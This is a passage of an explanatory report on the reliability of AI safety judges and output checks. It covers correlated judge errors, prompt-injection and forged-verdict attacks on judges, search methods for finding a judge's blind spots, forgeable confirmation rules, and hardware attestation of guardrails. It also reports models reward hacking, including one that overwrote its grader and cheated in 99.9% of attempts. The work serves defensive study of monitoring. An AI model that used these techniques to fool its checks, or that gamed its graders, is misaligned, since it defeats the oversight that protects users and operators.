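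Some of the shared errors may be artefacts of the labels. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which people disagree, and if all nine judges choose a defensible minority reading, the study counts nine errors. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes. None of the tasks asked a judge to decide whether an output was safe under a policy, which is a bigger limitation for output checks. Kohli also studied majority votes, but a cautious operator may block an output if any judge flags it, so only the outputs that every judge misses get through.

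It is unclear how much a better way of combining votes can help. The stable methods that Kohli tried closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voters. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the shared causes of error, such as a preference for long answers, separately from the quality of the text. Kohli reports that this method reduces the error of the combined scores by up to 25%, but expects it to meet the same limit. Gupta and Joshi list the question as unresolved.

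### Judges whose errors overlap less

Peng and colleagues got more hopeful results when they compared the errors that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 made in judging agents' work against written requirements. On average, the sets of errors overlapped by only 16.1% for research reports and 20.6% for coding records. The researchers conclude that these judges aren't interchangeable and that mistakes depend more on the judge than on the difficulty of the requirement.

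These percentages can't be compared directly with Kohli's correlation. Overlap between two judges usually means the number of errors both made divided by the number at least one made, and it rises with the error rate even when the errors are unrelated. The table presents the two studies' results in comparable terms. Its error rates for Peng and colleagues are rough estimates from the judges' balanced accuracies, and its correlations assume the usual definition of overlap.

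| | Average error rate | Overlap expected by chance | Overlap | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli's sentence pairs | 32% | 19% | 42% (calculated) | 0.39 |
| Research reports | about 7% | about 4% | 16.1% | about 0.2 |
| Coding records | about 13% | about 7% | 20.6% | about 0.2 |

An overlap of 16.1% is around four times what chance would produce, but the correlation is only about half of Kohli's. For two judges that each miss 10% of unsafe outputs, a correlation of 0.2 would give a joint miss rate of 2.8%. A second judge is much more useful at that rate than at a joint miss rate of 5.5%.

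The tasks probably account for some of the remaining difference. Peng and colleagues removed ambiguous requirements and had people settle disputed labels, whereas Kohli chose many sentences because they were disputed. The choice of models also matters, as Kohli's panel mixed strong and weak models of an earlier generation, while the other comparison used three recent leading ones. But using strong models doesn't guarantee a varied panel. When Kohli kept only the best model from each developer, the number of effective votes fell to 1.93.

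The direction of the errors may matter most for an output check. On coding records, GPT-5.4 erred on the strict side, while the other two judges sometimes accepted work that didn't meet the requirement. Wrongful rejections and wrongful acceptances are different errors, so pairing a strict judge with a lenient one automatically lowers the overlap. The two lenient judges could still accept much of the same faulty work. An operator who wants to reduce false safe verdicts needs to know how often the judges overlap on those verdicts alone.

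*A Coin Flip for Safety* does not contradict any of this. Its judges often failed together, but they read only the responses left after a filter had removed most of the easy cases.

### What makes a second judge different

The easiest way to get a second opinion is to call the same judge again. Peng and colleagues found that a majority vote over repeated calls improved accuracy, with most of the gain coming from the first three to five votes. Repetition averages out verdicts that vary from call to call, but it can't correct a mistake the judge makes every time. Using the model that wrote the output as the second judge is even worse if the format presents the output as its own work, because models tend to be lenient towards work presented as theirs.

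A check that works differently can add much more than a second judge. Suppose a small program reliably extracts the doses from a medication answer and adds them up. In the earlier example, it would catch all 100 answers that break the daily limit and miss the other 900 unsafe answers. One judge plus this program would miss only 18 of the 1,000, compared with about 68 for two judges. The program misses 90% of unsafe answers and a second judge misses 10%, but the program is the better addition here because it catches most of the answers the first judge misses. Running a coding agent's tests can complement a judge in the same way.

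Different evidence can also help a second check, but it may be less independent than it looks, and the check still has to be accurate. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested 38 ways of detecting harmful requests from the activations of 15 models. Methods using activations from just before the reply caught 44% of harmful requests, compared with 32% for the model's own refusals at the same false-alarm rate. But the gain was largest for the methods that most closely followed the model's decision to refuse, so they offered little protection where the model was fully willing to answer. Methods using activations from the end of the request followed that decision much less closely, but they did badly when requests were reworded. In every model, a simple classifier based on word frequencies ranked harm better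 than the original Latent Guard.

Karne tried to remove the blind spot by changing the training data, the third possible source of variety. He fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on 450 of the harmful requests and tested it on the other 197. After each round of training, Karne reset the threshold to flag 1% of ordinary harmless messages, so extra false alarms show up mainly on less ordinary ones. The last column uses XSTest, whose harmless prompts contain alarming words, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill a Python process.

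| Training data | Recall on answered indirect requests | False alarms on indirect harmless requests | False alarms on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original guard) | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| Harmful requests in all three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% |
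| The same, plus harmless requests with alarming words and a penalty | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% |

Training on all three wordings of the harmful requests nearly eliminated the misses, but the guard then flagged harmless requests because they were indirect. Adding harmless requests in all three wordings removed most of those false alarms. Training for the last version also penalised changes to the guard's original scores on harmless text. This halved the false alarms on XSTest, but they remained twelve times as common as before training. Average recall on 24 other collections of harmful prompts rose from 44% for the original guard to 52% for this version.

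Karne tried a more obvious remedy, adding 1,350 safe prompts that resemble harmful ones to the requests in their original wording, but recall on answered indirect requests fell to 4%. Those safe prompts were mostly indirect, so the guard learned to treat indirect wording as safe. If an operator trained both judges on such data, both would learn the same error.

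## Why adversarial text can exploit a judge

A judge's error is exploitable if the producer of the text can learn to trigger it. Such an error may be rare in ordinary outputs but become common once somebody wants an unsafe output released. Judges are open to exploitation for three reasons: they receive the text they assess through the same channel as their instructions, they rely on features that usually accompany safe text but don't make it safe, and anyone who can submit many outputs can search for their mistakes.

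### Instructions and data in one channel

A prompted judge reads its policy and the answer as one text, so any part of that text can influence the verdict. This includes text in the answer that is aimed at the judge, such as a claim that another check has already approved the answer. Ordinary software can avoid this problem by keeping its instructions separate from its data. For example, a program that adds up the doses in a medication answer only reads the numbers, so no sentence in the answer can change how it adds. The work on role confusion suggests that delimiter tags give a judge limited protection against text aimed at it.

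*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls this a content-author attack because the attacker is entitled to submit the text. Digital signatures and encryption don't prevent it, because nobody has altered the text on its way to the judge and a signature correctly confirms who sent it.

The paper's test framework, RobustJudge, covers 15 attack methods, eight defences and 13 judge models in its revised version. Eight of the attacks make a fixed change to an answer, and the other seven search for text that works. The researchers had a language model write deliberately poor answers to eight kinds of task, including translation, programming and mathematics, and confirmed by hand that they were poor. They then measured whether each attack improved the judge's assessment.

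The strongest attack, which combined several kinds of inserted text, succeeded in 94.55% of cases when four judges scored translations one at a time. "Success" means any rise in the score relative to the answer's quality, so a high success rate doesn't mean large rises. For GPT-5, the success rate across seven attacks was 82.82%, but the average adjusted rise was only about 1.2 points out of ten. If a check requires a score of 7, an answer that rises from 3 to 4 still fails.

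In the paper's other test, which is closer to a real decision, the judge had to choose between the poor answer and a good one. The combined attack made the four judges choose the poor one 51.06% of the time, about as often as they would by guessing. Success also depended on the task. Averaged over three attacks, judges chose the poor answer in about 70–74% of comparisons for summaries of text and code, but only 28–31% for logic, mathematics and factual knowledge, where the criterion for a good answer is clearer.

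Current judges seem to resist plain commands much better. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Attack, Different Judge*, sent identical attacks to eight systems, including GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. These systems checked users' requests and emails rather than AI outputs. Commands to the judge and simple justifications got at most 6% of previously blocked harmful requests past any system. The 6% may be partly chance, because GPT-6 Astra changed its decision on 7.5% of unaltered cases when they were repeated.

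Forged verdicts, which are text made to look like the result of an earlier check, were more effective. The study's main subject was Jev, a judge from TypeSafe AI that returns probabilities for preset questions and writes no text. Jev receives the developer's questions in a separate field from the material it assesses. None of the forgeries worked against Jev on harmful requests, but a combination of two made it pass 29% of the phishing emails it had flagged, compared with 33% for GPT-6 Astra and 8–11% for three GLM models.

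Separate fields therefore didn't fully protect Jev, because the model still has to combine what it reads in both. Li, Huang and colleagues suggest that forgeries work better on phishing because no single cue decides whether an email is phishing, whereas a harmful request matches a listed hazard. Their explanation fits the difference between summaries and mathematics in RobustJudge, but the phishing evidence comes from one collection, in which Jev had flagged only 62 emails.

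### Templates and defences

Operators can change the judge's prompt template, the fixed text around the material it assesses. Li, Xu and colleagues compared three widely used templates on translation. They built a fourth by replacing one component of the Arena-Hard template at a time and keeping the versions that best resisted an attack that makes the task look already finished. The table shows how often each judge chose the poor translation under that attack.

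| Judge | Vanilla | Arena-Hard | Google Vertex | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat 3.5 | 13% | 3% | 7% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5% | 39% | 28% | 3% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 96% | 49% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 0% | 73% | 2% |

The Arena-Hard template was the best of the four for Llama and by far the worst for Mistral, so an operator can't choose a template based on another model's results. Al Masoud and colleagues, summarising an earlier version of the study, report differences of up to 40 percentage points between templates, and several in this table are larger. The optimised template helped Qwen and Mistral a great deal, but on OpenChat, the model used to optimise it, it did worse against this attack than the template it started from.

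RobustJudge also compares defences. Some try to detect an attack before the judge reads the text, and others change the prompt or the text to weaken the attack. Without a defence, about 60% of attacks on translation judges succeeded.

| Defence | Attacks that still succeeded | Normal usefulness kept | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting text that a language model finds improbable | 28% | 43% | Two scoring passes |
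| The same, in short sections | 22% | 40% | One pass per section, plus one |
| Asking a language model to detect attacks | 27% | 67% | One model call |
| Splitting words into unusual pieces | 17% | 30% | Almost none |
| Putting delimiters around the answer | 61% | 93% | Almost none |
| Repeating the instructions after the answer | 64% | 92% | Almost none |
| Warning the judge about attacks | 62% | 93% | Almost none |
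| Structured fields with reserved markers removed | 60% | 84% | Almost none |

The simple defences that try to separate instructions from data in the prompt had almost no effect, and the defences that worked made the judge much less useful. The "Usefulness" column is only a rough guide because its first three rows show the share of harmless answers that the detector accepted, while the rest show how well the judge kept its normal scores.

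Li, Xu and colleagues rate the language-model detector the best compromise on a measure that gives equal weight to attacks and lost usefulness. Most operators face far more harmless text than attacks, so lost usefulness matters more for them. Suppose 100 of 10,000 answers contain an attack. At the rates in the table, the detector would prevent about 32 successful attacks and reject about 3,300 harmless answers. Its results also varied widely between languages. None of the attackers adapted to the defence, so the figures for attacks that still succeed could be too low.

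### Signs of safety that anyone can add

An attacker can exploit a judge without giving it an instruction. If the judge has learned to treat certain wording as a sign of safety, as WildGuard did with refusals, the attacker can add that wording to harmful text.

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested whether added text could change a judge's verdict, using 596 model responses that people had labelled. Gao added only harmless framing to each harmful response, without changing its original wording. Three small language models prompted to act as judges changed their verdicts to safe on 57%, 83% and 100% of the harmful responses they had caught. The HarmBench classifier, a trained judge, did so on 3.4% of those it had caught.

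Two people then reviewed 80 of the responses that had fooled a judge. They initially disagreed on five, but after resolving those, they agreed that all 80 were still harmful. In two of the five, the added refusal had also misled one of the reviewers.

The prompted judges performed poorly even without an attack. Their recall ranged from 6% to 65%, and the judge that changed every verdict had initially caught only 16 harmful responses. The comparison also doesn't show that trained classifiers generally resist such attacks. The HarmBench classifier did much worse when Eiras and colleagues rewrote whole responses as stories, so it may resist added text better than rewriting.

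The effect can even reverse, depending on what a classifier has learned. In the phishing test, one sentence giving the email a harmless purpose made Llama Guard 3 miss 62% of the emails it had caught without it. A similar sentence made Prompt Guard 2, which Meta trained to detect hidden instructions, flag all the attacks in another test, up from about two-thirds. Li, Huang and colleagues suggest that a model trained on such attacks treats any comment about its input as suspicious.

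Some apparent failures are hard to classify. When the researchers added a sentence that narrowed harmful requests to a general explanation, GPT-6 Astra passed 56% of the requests it had previously blocked, and Jev passed 9%. Passing the narrower request may be correct, since a general explanation can be harmless. Jev was stricter, but it also flagged 27% of harmless requests, compared with 9–17% for the language models.

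### Searching for a judge's errors

An attacker who doesn't know a judge's weaknesses can look for them by trial and error. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) points out that this search requires only repeated feedback, not the checker's source code. The paper is about checkers that supply training rewards, but a person who sees which outputs a service releases gets the same kind of feedback.

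An attacker with more access to the judge can search more effectively. Gao first used the HarmBench classifier's probability scores to choose among prepared framings, which fooled the classifier in 1 of 15 cases. A second search used the classifier's weights to calculate which added characters would lower the score. It succeeded in 21 of 30 cases, all of them responses that the classifier had confidently labeled harmful. Gao allowed only 50 steps per case, so a longer search would probably have succeeded more often. Anyone can run such a search against a judge whose weights are public.

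Keeping a judge's weights private helps only if attacks developed on other models don't work on it. The evidence on whether they do is mixed. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 50.5–62.6% of attacks carried over between open models. In RobustJudge, attacks tuned to one model's weights carried over poorly, but the fixed combination of inserted text worked on all four judges. Readable text may carry over better than strings of characters tuned to a particular model.

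Hiding the judge's scores may also help less than an operator would expect. Li, Huang and colleagues allowed at most eight queries per request and chose 50 requests that each judge had blocked by a small margin. With access to the judge's probabilities, the search got 11 requests past GPT-6 Astra and 5 past Jev. With access to only the final decision, it got 14 past GPT-6 Astra and 4 past Jev. These differences could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign in the results that hiding the scores stopped the attacker. The full search against Jev took about 200 seconds and cost five cents.

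Search can also succeed where fixed attacks fail. RobustJudge's fixed attacks barely changed the scores given by a commercial judging service on Alibaba Cloud. But when the researchers combined text found by search with irrelevant padding, the overall score for one flawed answer varied between about 4 and 8 out of 10, depending on the length. They tested only one answer, so the result shows that the weakness exists but not how common it is.

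### Random and exploitable errors in training

Training can turn a judge's errors into a much larger problem, because the model that produces the text also searches for answers that exploit those errors. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several answers to a question, and a checker, which may be a rule, a set of software tests or a judge, gives each a reward of 1 or 0. Training then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

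Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of errors in these checkers and found that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. An error is random if it doesn't depend on anything in the question or the answer, apart from whether the answer is right. Suppose the checker accepts a share m of wrong answers and rejects a share a of right ones. A right answer then earns 1 − a on average and a wrong one earns m, so the difference is

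J = 1 − a − m

With a = 0.1 and m = 0.2, right answers get an average reward of 0.9 and wrong ones get 0.2. J is 0.7 instead of 1, so the reward still favours right answers, but less strongly. If J is 0, the model has nothing to learn from, and if J is negative, training favours wrong answers.

Some models can tolerate a lot of this noise. In one study in the review, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on a mathematics test even though researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of questions. With correct rewards it reached 75.85%. But Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when they reversed 30%, so tolerance depends on the model as well as on J.

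A checker's errors are exploitable when the wrong answers it accepts share a feature that the model can learn to produce. Suppose a checker accepts 1 in 1,000 wrong answers. If it accepts them at random, they have nothing in common, so the model can't learn to produce more of them. Now suppose it accepts every wrong answer that contains a certain phrase, which initially appears in 1 in 1,000 wrong answers. The error rate starts out the same, but training on each accepted answer makes the phrase more likely. If the phrase became twice as common in every round of training, almost every answer would contain it after ten rounds, and the checker would accept almost every wrong answer.

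*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested this by planting errors in a checker for simple arithmetic tasks. With one trigger, accuracy ended at 0.6%, against 85.6% with a correct checker. With another, accuracy stopped improving at 64.3%. The model didn't learn to exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. According to Gupta and Joshi, the damage depended on how often the model used the trigger at the start and how much reward it gained by using it. A rare trigger is therefore less dangerous only if the model seldom produces it in training. Neither the checker's overall error rate nor J predicted the outcome.

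Similar failures occur without planted errors. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a judge tended to accept answers that began with a generic reasoning phrase, and 94.26% of the model's outputs became that phrase. In another, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly because the model learned to return empty answers that the judge accepted. Training the judge further on the triggers found so far prevented these collapses, but a new search found triggers that the improved judges accepted 9–31% of the time.

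Two repairs to a checker can therefore remove equally many errors but affect the trained model differently. In *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), the accuracy of models trained with two such repairs differed by up to 38 percentage points. Some systematic errors do little harm because the model never learns to use them. In one case from the review, weak software tests inflated the training reward but left accuracy on other tests unchanged.

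This evidence comes from a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used a version of Qwen, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

### Checks that play no part in training

If a check only decides which outputs to release, the model gets no reward for fooling it, so it doesn't learn to trigger the check's errors that way. But random errors are harder to tolerate than in training, which can absorb them by averaging over many answers. Each false safe verdict releases an unsafe output, whatever caused the error.

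Users and automated systems can also find and exploit a judge's errors. A user can rephrase a request until the judge passes the answer, then share what worked. A system that asks for a new attempt whenever the judge rejects an output can find these errors without anyone intending it to. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites earlier work on programs that keep generating code until it passes a set of tests. Wrongly accepted code limits the accuracy of this method, and more computing power can't raise that limit.

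Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 1 of 100 attempts, and the tests accept every correct solution as well as 1 wrong solution per 100 attempts. Half of the accepted solutions will be wrong, no matter how many times the model tries. An agent that proposes another action after each denial has a similar problem. Some of its later proposals will pass because they are safer, and others because the judge missed the danger.

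Release verdicts can also become a training signal if the developer later trains a new model on the outputs that passed. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that trained six models on recorded solutions, only 1.2% of which cheated the checker. When the models later underwent reinforcement learning, two began to cheat within 100 steps.

### Confirmations that an attacker can forge

One possible solution is to replace the judge with a fixed rule, which has no instructions for an attacker to override. *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing* (Fujiyama and Shamim, 2026) tests this idea on software that looks for security weaknesses in websites and other online services. The software sends a test attack to a service, reads the reply and decides whether the attack worked. If a fixed rule finds the right evidence, the software reports the weakness as "confirmed by observation",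 which sounds more certain than a judge's opinion.

An attacker who controls the reply may be able to forge this confirmation, for example to push an invented weakness to the front of a queue. This produces a false report of danger rather than a false safe verdict, but in both cases someone writes the evidence to get the result they want.

The paper predicts whether a decision is forgeable from two yes-or-no questions:

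G = R × K

An attacker can forge a decision only if data they control reaches it and they can know or predict the value that decides it. A rule that checks the reply for well-known words meets both conditions. A rule that checks for a random value generated for that test doesn't meet the second condition, because an outsider can't predict the value. A rule that checks for a signal on the tester's own server doesn't meet the first.

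The researchers derived this criterion from the 15 confirmation rules in one program, nine of which they could forge. They then applied it to 16 rules from six other modules. Before attacking any of them, they read the code, wrote down a prediction for each rule, and recorded a digital fingerprint of the list so that any later change would be detectable. They were able to forge all 12 rules they had predicted to be forgeable, and none of the other four.

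That perfect score depends on an extra ability that the researchers gave the attacker after one prediction failed. They applied the change to every rule in that module. With the original, weaker attacker, 13 of the 16 predictions were correct. The criterion also did well on 10,925 rules from a public collection, but the researchers tested these using the rules' written specifications and didn't attack running systems.

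Attackers needed less text to exploit fixed rules than judges. In a test with a fixed list of attacks, one rule failed when the attacker controlled 2% of the reply, or about 6 characters. The judges that failed did so at a median of 50%, or about 157 characters, and three of the eight judges almost never failed. An adaptive search then looked for the shortest text that worked. It needed 3 characters for the simplest rule, while the medians for four judges ranged from 20 to 79 characters. One of these four had almost never failed in the first test, but the search succeeded against it in 8 of 12 cases.

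A stricter rule did not solve the problem. The researchers wrote six versions of a rule that looks for exposed private data. Two versions that searched for words failed in 88% of cases when one sentence was added telling a human reader that the service was safe. Versions that required structured data were unaffected by the sentence but accepted a forged data field. Two others that looked for values shaped like passwords or keys raised false alarms on 79% and 66% of unaltered replies.

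### Moving the evidence out of reach

Fujiyama and Shamim therefore changed the source of the evidence. Their new policy confirms a weakness if at least one of the unforgeable rules detects it, or if at least two of the forgeable rules do.

| Check | Forged confirmations | Genuine weaknesses confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Original rules | 97% | 100% |
| Majority of six judges | 6% | 55% |
| Original rules or judges | 99% | 100% |
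| New policy | 0% | 18% |

The original rules confirm 100% of genuine weaknesses by definition, because the researchers used those rules to decide which weaknesses were genuine. Adding the judges to the rules made forgery slightly easier, because either the rules or the judges could confirm a weakness, so an attacker had to get past only one. An output check has the same problem if it releases an output when either of two judges gives a safe verdict. Requiring safe verdicts from both avoids this.

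The new policy stopped all the forgeries but confirmed only 18% of the genuine weaknesses, because each of these had triggered only one rule. Its second route still depends on evidence the attacker can write, so an attacker who triggered two forgeable rules at once could in principle get through. The 0% therefore applies only to the attacks the researchers tried.

They recovered the lost weaknesses by adding a third verdict, "escalate", which sends a case to a person. No genuine weakness then went unnoticed, and no forgery was confirmed automatically. But people had to examine the other 82% of genuine weaknesses, as well as 97% of the attacked replies. An attacker could overwhelm the reviewers by sending enough forgeries.

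This protection works only if the attacker is an outsider. A hostile scanned service can defeat it because the test request contains both the random value and the address of the tester's server, so the service can copy the value or send the signal itself. When the researchers gave the attacker this access, every rule in the public collection that an outsider could not forge became forgeable.

A test suite is good evidence about an AI agent's code only if the agent can't alter the tests or their results. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which the model Phi-4-mini could overwrite the program that graded it. The model ended up cheating in 99.9% of its attempts and solved only 1.2% of the tasks.

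Outside evidence is also available only for some policies. Software can run an agent's tests or check with a bank that a payment went through. The medication check can fetch the leaflet directly instead of relying on the answer's account of it. But if the policy concerns the wording of an answer, such as whether it encourages self-harm, the evidence is the answer itself, which comes from the party being checked. The check then still needs a judge, with all of a judge's weaknesses.

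### Whether fixed rules are safer

The results show that deterministic checks, which always give the same verdict on the same input, are not always safer than judges. The rule that failed after 3 characters and the rules that an outsider couldn't forge were all deterministic. They differed in whether the attacker could write and predict the evidence.

Studies of training rewards have found similar weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi cite an attacker that, for 28.5% of a sample of programming tasks, found code that was known to be wrong but passed the official tests. They also cite judges that accepted nearly empty answers, at average rates from 6.0% for OpenAI's o1 to 80.6% for Llama 3 70B. Even a formal proof checker guarantees only that a proof establishes the statement as written, which may differ from what its author intended.

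Fujiyama and Shamim's comparison of the effort needed to fool judges and fixed rules is less general than the criterion. All eight judges were open models with 7 to 16 billion parameters, 84% of the test evidence came from one application, and Shamim works for the company that develops the software. Larger judges might be harder to fool, and a rule that checks something more specific than a list of words might be harder to satisfy with forged evidence. Fixed rules still have a practical advantage, because an engineer can read the code and see which evidence a rule uses before anyone attacks it.

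## Proving that a check ran is not proving that it was right

Suppose the company behind the medication assistant advertises that a well-known guard model reads every answer before release. A user who sees only the answers can't tell whether this is true. The company may have switched the guard off to save money or given it last year's leaflet. Cryptographic methods can let outsiders verify much of this, but they can't show that the guard's verdict was right.

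### Five questions about integrity

Verdict integrity covers five separate questions.

1. Did the declared check run? A typing error in a settings file can be enough to remove it. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), which audits AI agents for the damage they do, reports that a wrong server name would have silently dropped one of its checks and could have turned a failure into a pass. None of the study's 76 checks had this error, but the software would not have reported one until the researchers added a safeguard.
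2. Did it run on this output? The software may check a draft and send a later revision.
3. Did it apply the declared policy? The judge may have received an old leaflet or an edited prompt.
4. Did the verdict reach the release step unaltered? Any program between the judge and the release step could change "unsafe" to "safe", by mistake or on purpose.
5. Did the release step obey the verdict? *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) distinguishes between stopping an action before it runs and withholding its result afterwards. If an agent has already sent an email, withholding the confirmation doesn't bring the email back.

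Even if the answer to all five questions is yes, the judge may have been wrong. The table shows the four combinations for the medication check.

| | Handling intact | Handling broken |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict correct | The answer recommends four tablets at once. The judge calls it unsafe, and the software withholds it. | The judge calls the four-tablet answer unsafe, but the software sends it anyway. |
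| Verdict wrong | The answer recommends two tablets every four hours, or twelve a day. The judge passes it, and the software sends it. | The judge passes the twelve-tablet answer, but the software loses the verdict and withholds the answer. |

When the judge gives a wrong verdict but the software loses it and withholds the answer, the two faults cancel out and the user is safe by luck. The other faults each show the user a dangerous answer, but they need different repairs. Stopping the four-tablet answer required better handling of the verdict, while stopping the twelve-tablet answer required a better judge.

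Agents that spend money raise the same problem. *RAILS* (de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026), a proposal for settling disputes over agents' purchases, separates what an agent was allowed to do, what it did, and whether this met the user's request. An agent can have valid permission to book a flight, pay for it correctly and still choose the wrong airport.

### From hashes to attestation

A hash function turns a text or program of any length into a short string that serves as its fingerprint. Changing a single character produces a different string, and there is no practical way to find another text with the same hash. If the operator publishes the hash of the answer that the judge read, a user can compute the hash of the answer they received and compare the two. But a hash doesn't show who computed it, so someone who alters the answer can publish a new hash to match.

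An operator can use a private key to sign a statement digitally. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed the statement and that nobody has changed it since. But the operator could sign the statement "the guard read this answer and returned safe" without ever running the guard. The signature would still be valid, because it only shows who signed the statement and that it hasn't changed.

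Trusted execution environments are designed to close this gap. They are isolated, hardware-protected areas of a computer where the machine's operator can't alter a running program. The platform also holds a signing key that the operator can't use directly. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses such an environment to let a developer prove that a public guard ran without revealing their private agent.

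1. The environment loads a public program f, which contains the guard, and computes a hash of it called the measurement, m.
2. The program takes the user's question x and the developer's private agent s, and produces a guarded response r = f(x, s).
3. The program computes d = Hash(x, r), which ties the question to the response.
4. The environment signs a document that contains m and d. This document is the attestation.
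5. The user checks the signature against the platform's published certificate, compares m with the hash of the public program, and recomputes d from the question and response.

If everything matches, the user knows that the public program produced this response to this question. The agent stays private because the user never needs to see it.

The paper allows a version of d that covers only the response, for when the question isn't important. With that version, a developer could take an attested "Yes, that's fine" from a conversation about drinking water and present it as the reply to a question about taking five tablets.

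The user also has to trust whoever controls the signing key. *AEX* (2026), a scheme for signing the responses of commercial language models, acknowledges that if the signer is malicious, a valid attestation proves only that this signer signed it. It also lists what its signatures do not establish, including whether the answer is true, which model weights produced it and whether the provider added hidden instructions.

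### An attested guard that missed almost half

Jin and colleagues tested their system with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in an isolated environment on Amazon's cloud. They altered a line of the guard's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the attestation in 100, and the response in another 100. The user's verification step detected every change. Each change either alters a hash or invalidates the signature, so detection was expected, and the test mainly shows that the software implements the method correctly.

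They also measured the accuracy of the guard, Llama Guard 3, on a collection of conversations called ToxicChat. It had a recall of 0.54 on unsafe content and a precision of 0.59, so it would miss 46 of every 100 unsafe items, and about four in ten of its flags would be false alarms. A user who received one of the missed items could still successfully verify its attestation. The second guard they tested, a fact-checking program called Loki, caught 81% of non-factual answers but wrongly flagged 39% of factual ones.

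Running inside the isolated environment made every step slower, as the table shows.

| Step | Ordinary server | Isolated environment | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 421 ms | 547 ms | 30% |
| Writing a response (ToxicChat) | 2,050 ms | 2,828 ms | 38% |
| Loki fact check | 15,964 ms | 20,408 ms | 28% |
| Writing a response (factual questions) | 1,930 ms | 2,408 ms | 25% |

The paper reports an average increase of 34%, which matches the two ToxicChat rows, but all four rows average 30%. Creating an attestation took another 98 milliseconds and verifying it took 5, which hardly matters in a chat. The server's hourly price rose more steeply, from about 1 cent to 19 cents, because the environment has to keep all of the guard's software in memory.

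The proof requires users to trust Amazon to measure the program correctly and protect the signing key. In these experiments, they would also have to trust the service that ran the guard model, Llama Guard 3, because the model was outside the isolated environment. The attested program sent each text to the model over the internet through a company called OpenRouter. Such a program can confirm that it contacted the real service, but the attestation doesn't show which model the service ran.

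The guard has to be public for users to verify it, so a dishonest developer can study it and search for harmful answers that it passes. The developer's agent is also loaded after the environment has measured the program. If the agent can run commands in that environment, it may be able to bypass the guard, so Jin and colleagues suggest accepting only agents that consist of written prompts. They warn developers not to advertise a proof that a guard ran as a proof of safety.

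### What KNOX attests about its judge

The judge can also run inside the isolated environment. In *KNOX*, Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026) built a system that does this so that regulators can observe an AI agent before it goes on the market without access to the developer's model weights. One model plans the agent's actions from the user's request and another carries them out. A monitor compares each action with the plan before the action runs.

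Most of the monitor's comparisons are exact. For example, it blocks a proposed action if the action's hash differs from that of the planned action. But an exact comparison cannot determine whether sending someone's medical results to an insurer complies with privacy law. KNOX uses a language model, Qwen3.5-9B, to judge this under the EU's data protection regulation (GDPR) and the US health privacy law (HIPAA).

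The attestation for each of these judgments covers a description of the action, the text of the regulation, the judge's weights, the fixed prompt with its examples, and the label the judge returned. A regulator can identify the judge by the hash of its weights and conclude that it gave this label to this action, and that the monitor blocked the action if and only if the label was "non-compliant". Duddu and colleagues call the label's correctness "an empirical property" of the judge, and only testing can show how often the judge is right.

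Their own tests gave different results depending on which model carried out the actions.

| Model carrying out the actions | Non-compliant disclosures blocked | Compliant disclosures allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 96% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 81.8% | 92.5% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 100% | 90% |

The judge was the same in all three rows, so its attestations would have looked equally good even though its miss rate ranged from 0% to 18.2%. The test used 75 disclosures of each kind and counted only those the model made, so some of these rates may come from few cases. The cases were also fairly clean, because the compliant and non-compliant versions differed only in whether the law permitted the recipient and whether the person had consented.

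The judge can also return "not-applicable", which calls for a person to check the action. But the paper defines the monitor as blocking only actions labelled "non-compliant". If the judge wrongly labels a disclosure as covered by neither law, the data may have left before anyone checks the disclosure.

KNOX also protects the record of what happened. It computes a hash m_i of each entry and links the entries in a chain:

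c_i = H(c_(i−1) ‖ seq_i ‖ m_i)

Here H is the hash function, seq_i is the entry's position, and ‖ joins values together. Each link depends on all the earlier ones, so deleting a blocked action from the record changes every later value, including the last. The hardware signs only the last value and a similar summary of the record's structure, so a single signature, which takes about 4 milliseconds, can cover a whole session. The total overhead was below 1%, excluding the overhead of running the models in an isolated environment.

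An accurate record of everything that reached the monitor doesn't include what bypassed it. In 100 tests of forbidden requests to the operating system, the monitor alone prevented 74. It stopped every request that passed through it, but a compromised tool can bypass it by making requests from inside the tool's own code. Restrictions in the operating system stopped the remaining 26. The hardware signature doesn't directly show that those restrictions were in place, and Duddu and colleagues leave that problem for future work.

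The guarantees also assume that the hardware is secure. KNOX excludes attacks by someone with physical access to the machine, although it cites recent work in which researchers extracted secrets from such hardware by intercepting traffic to the computer's memory. According to the paper, KNOX's security properties would apply once manufacturers have defended against these attacks.

### Signing the wrong requirements

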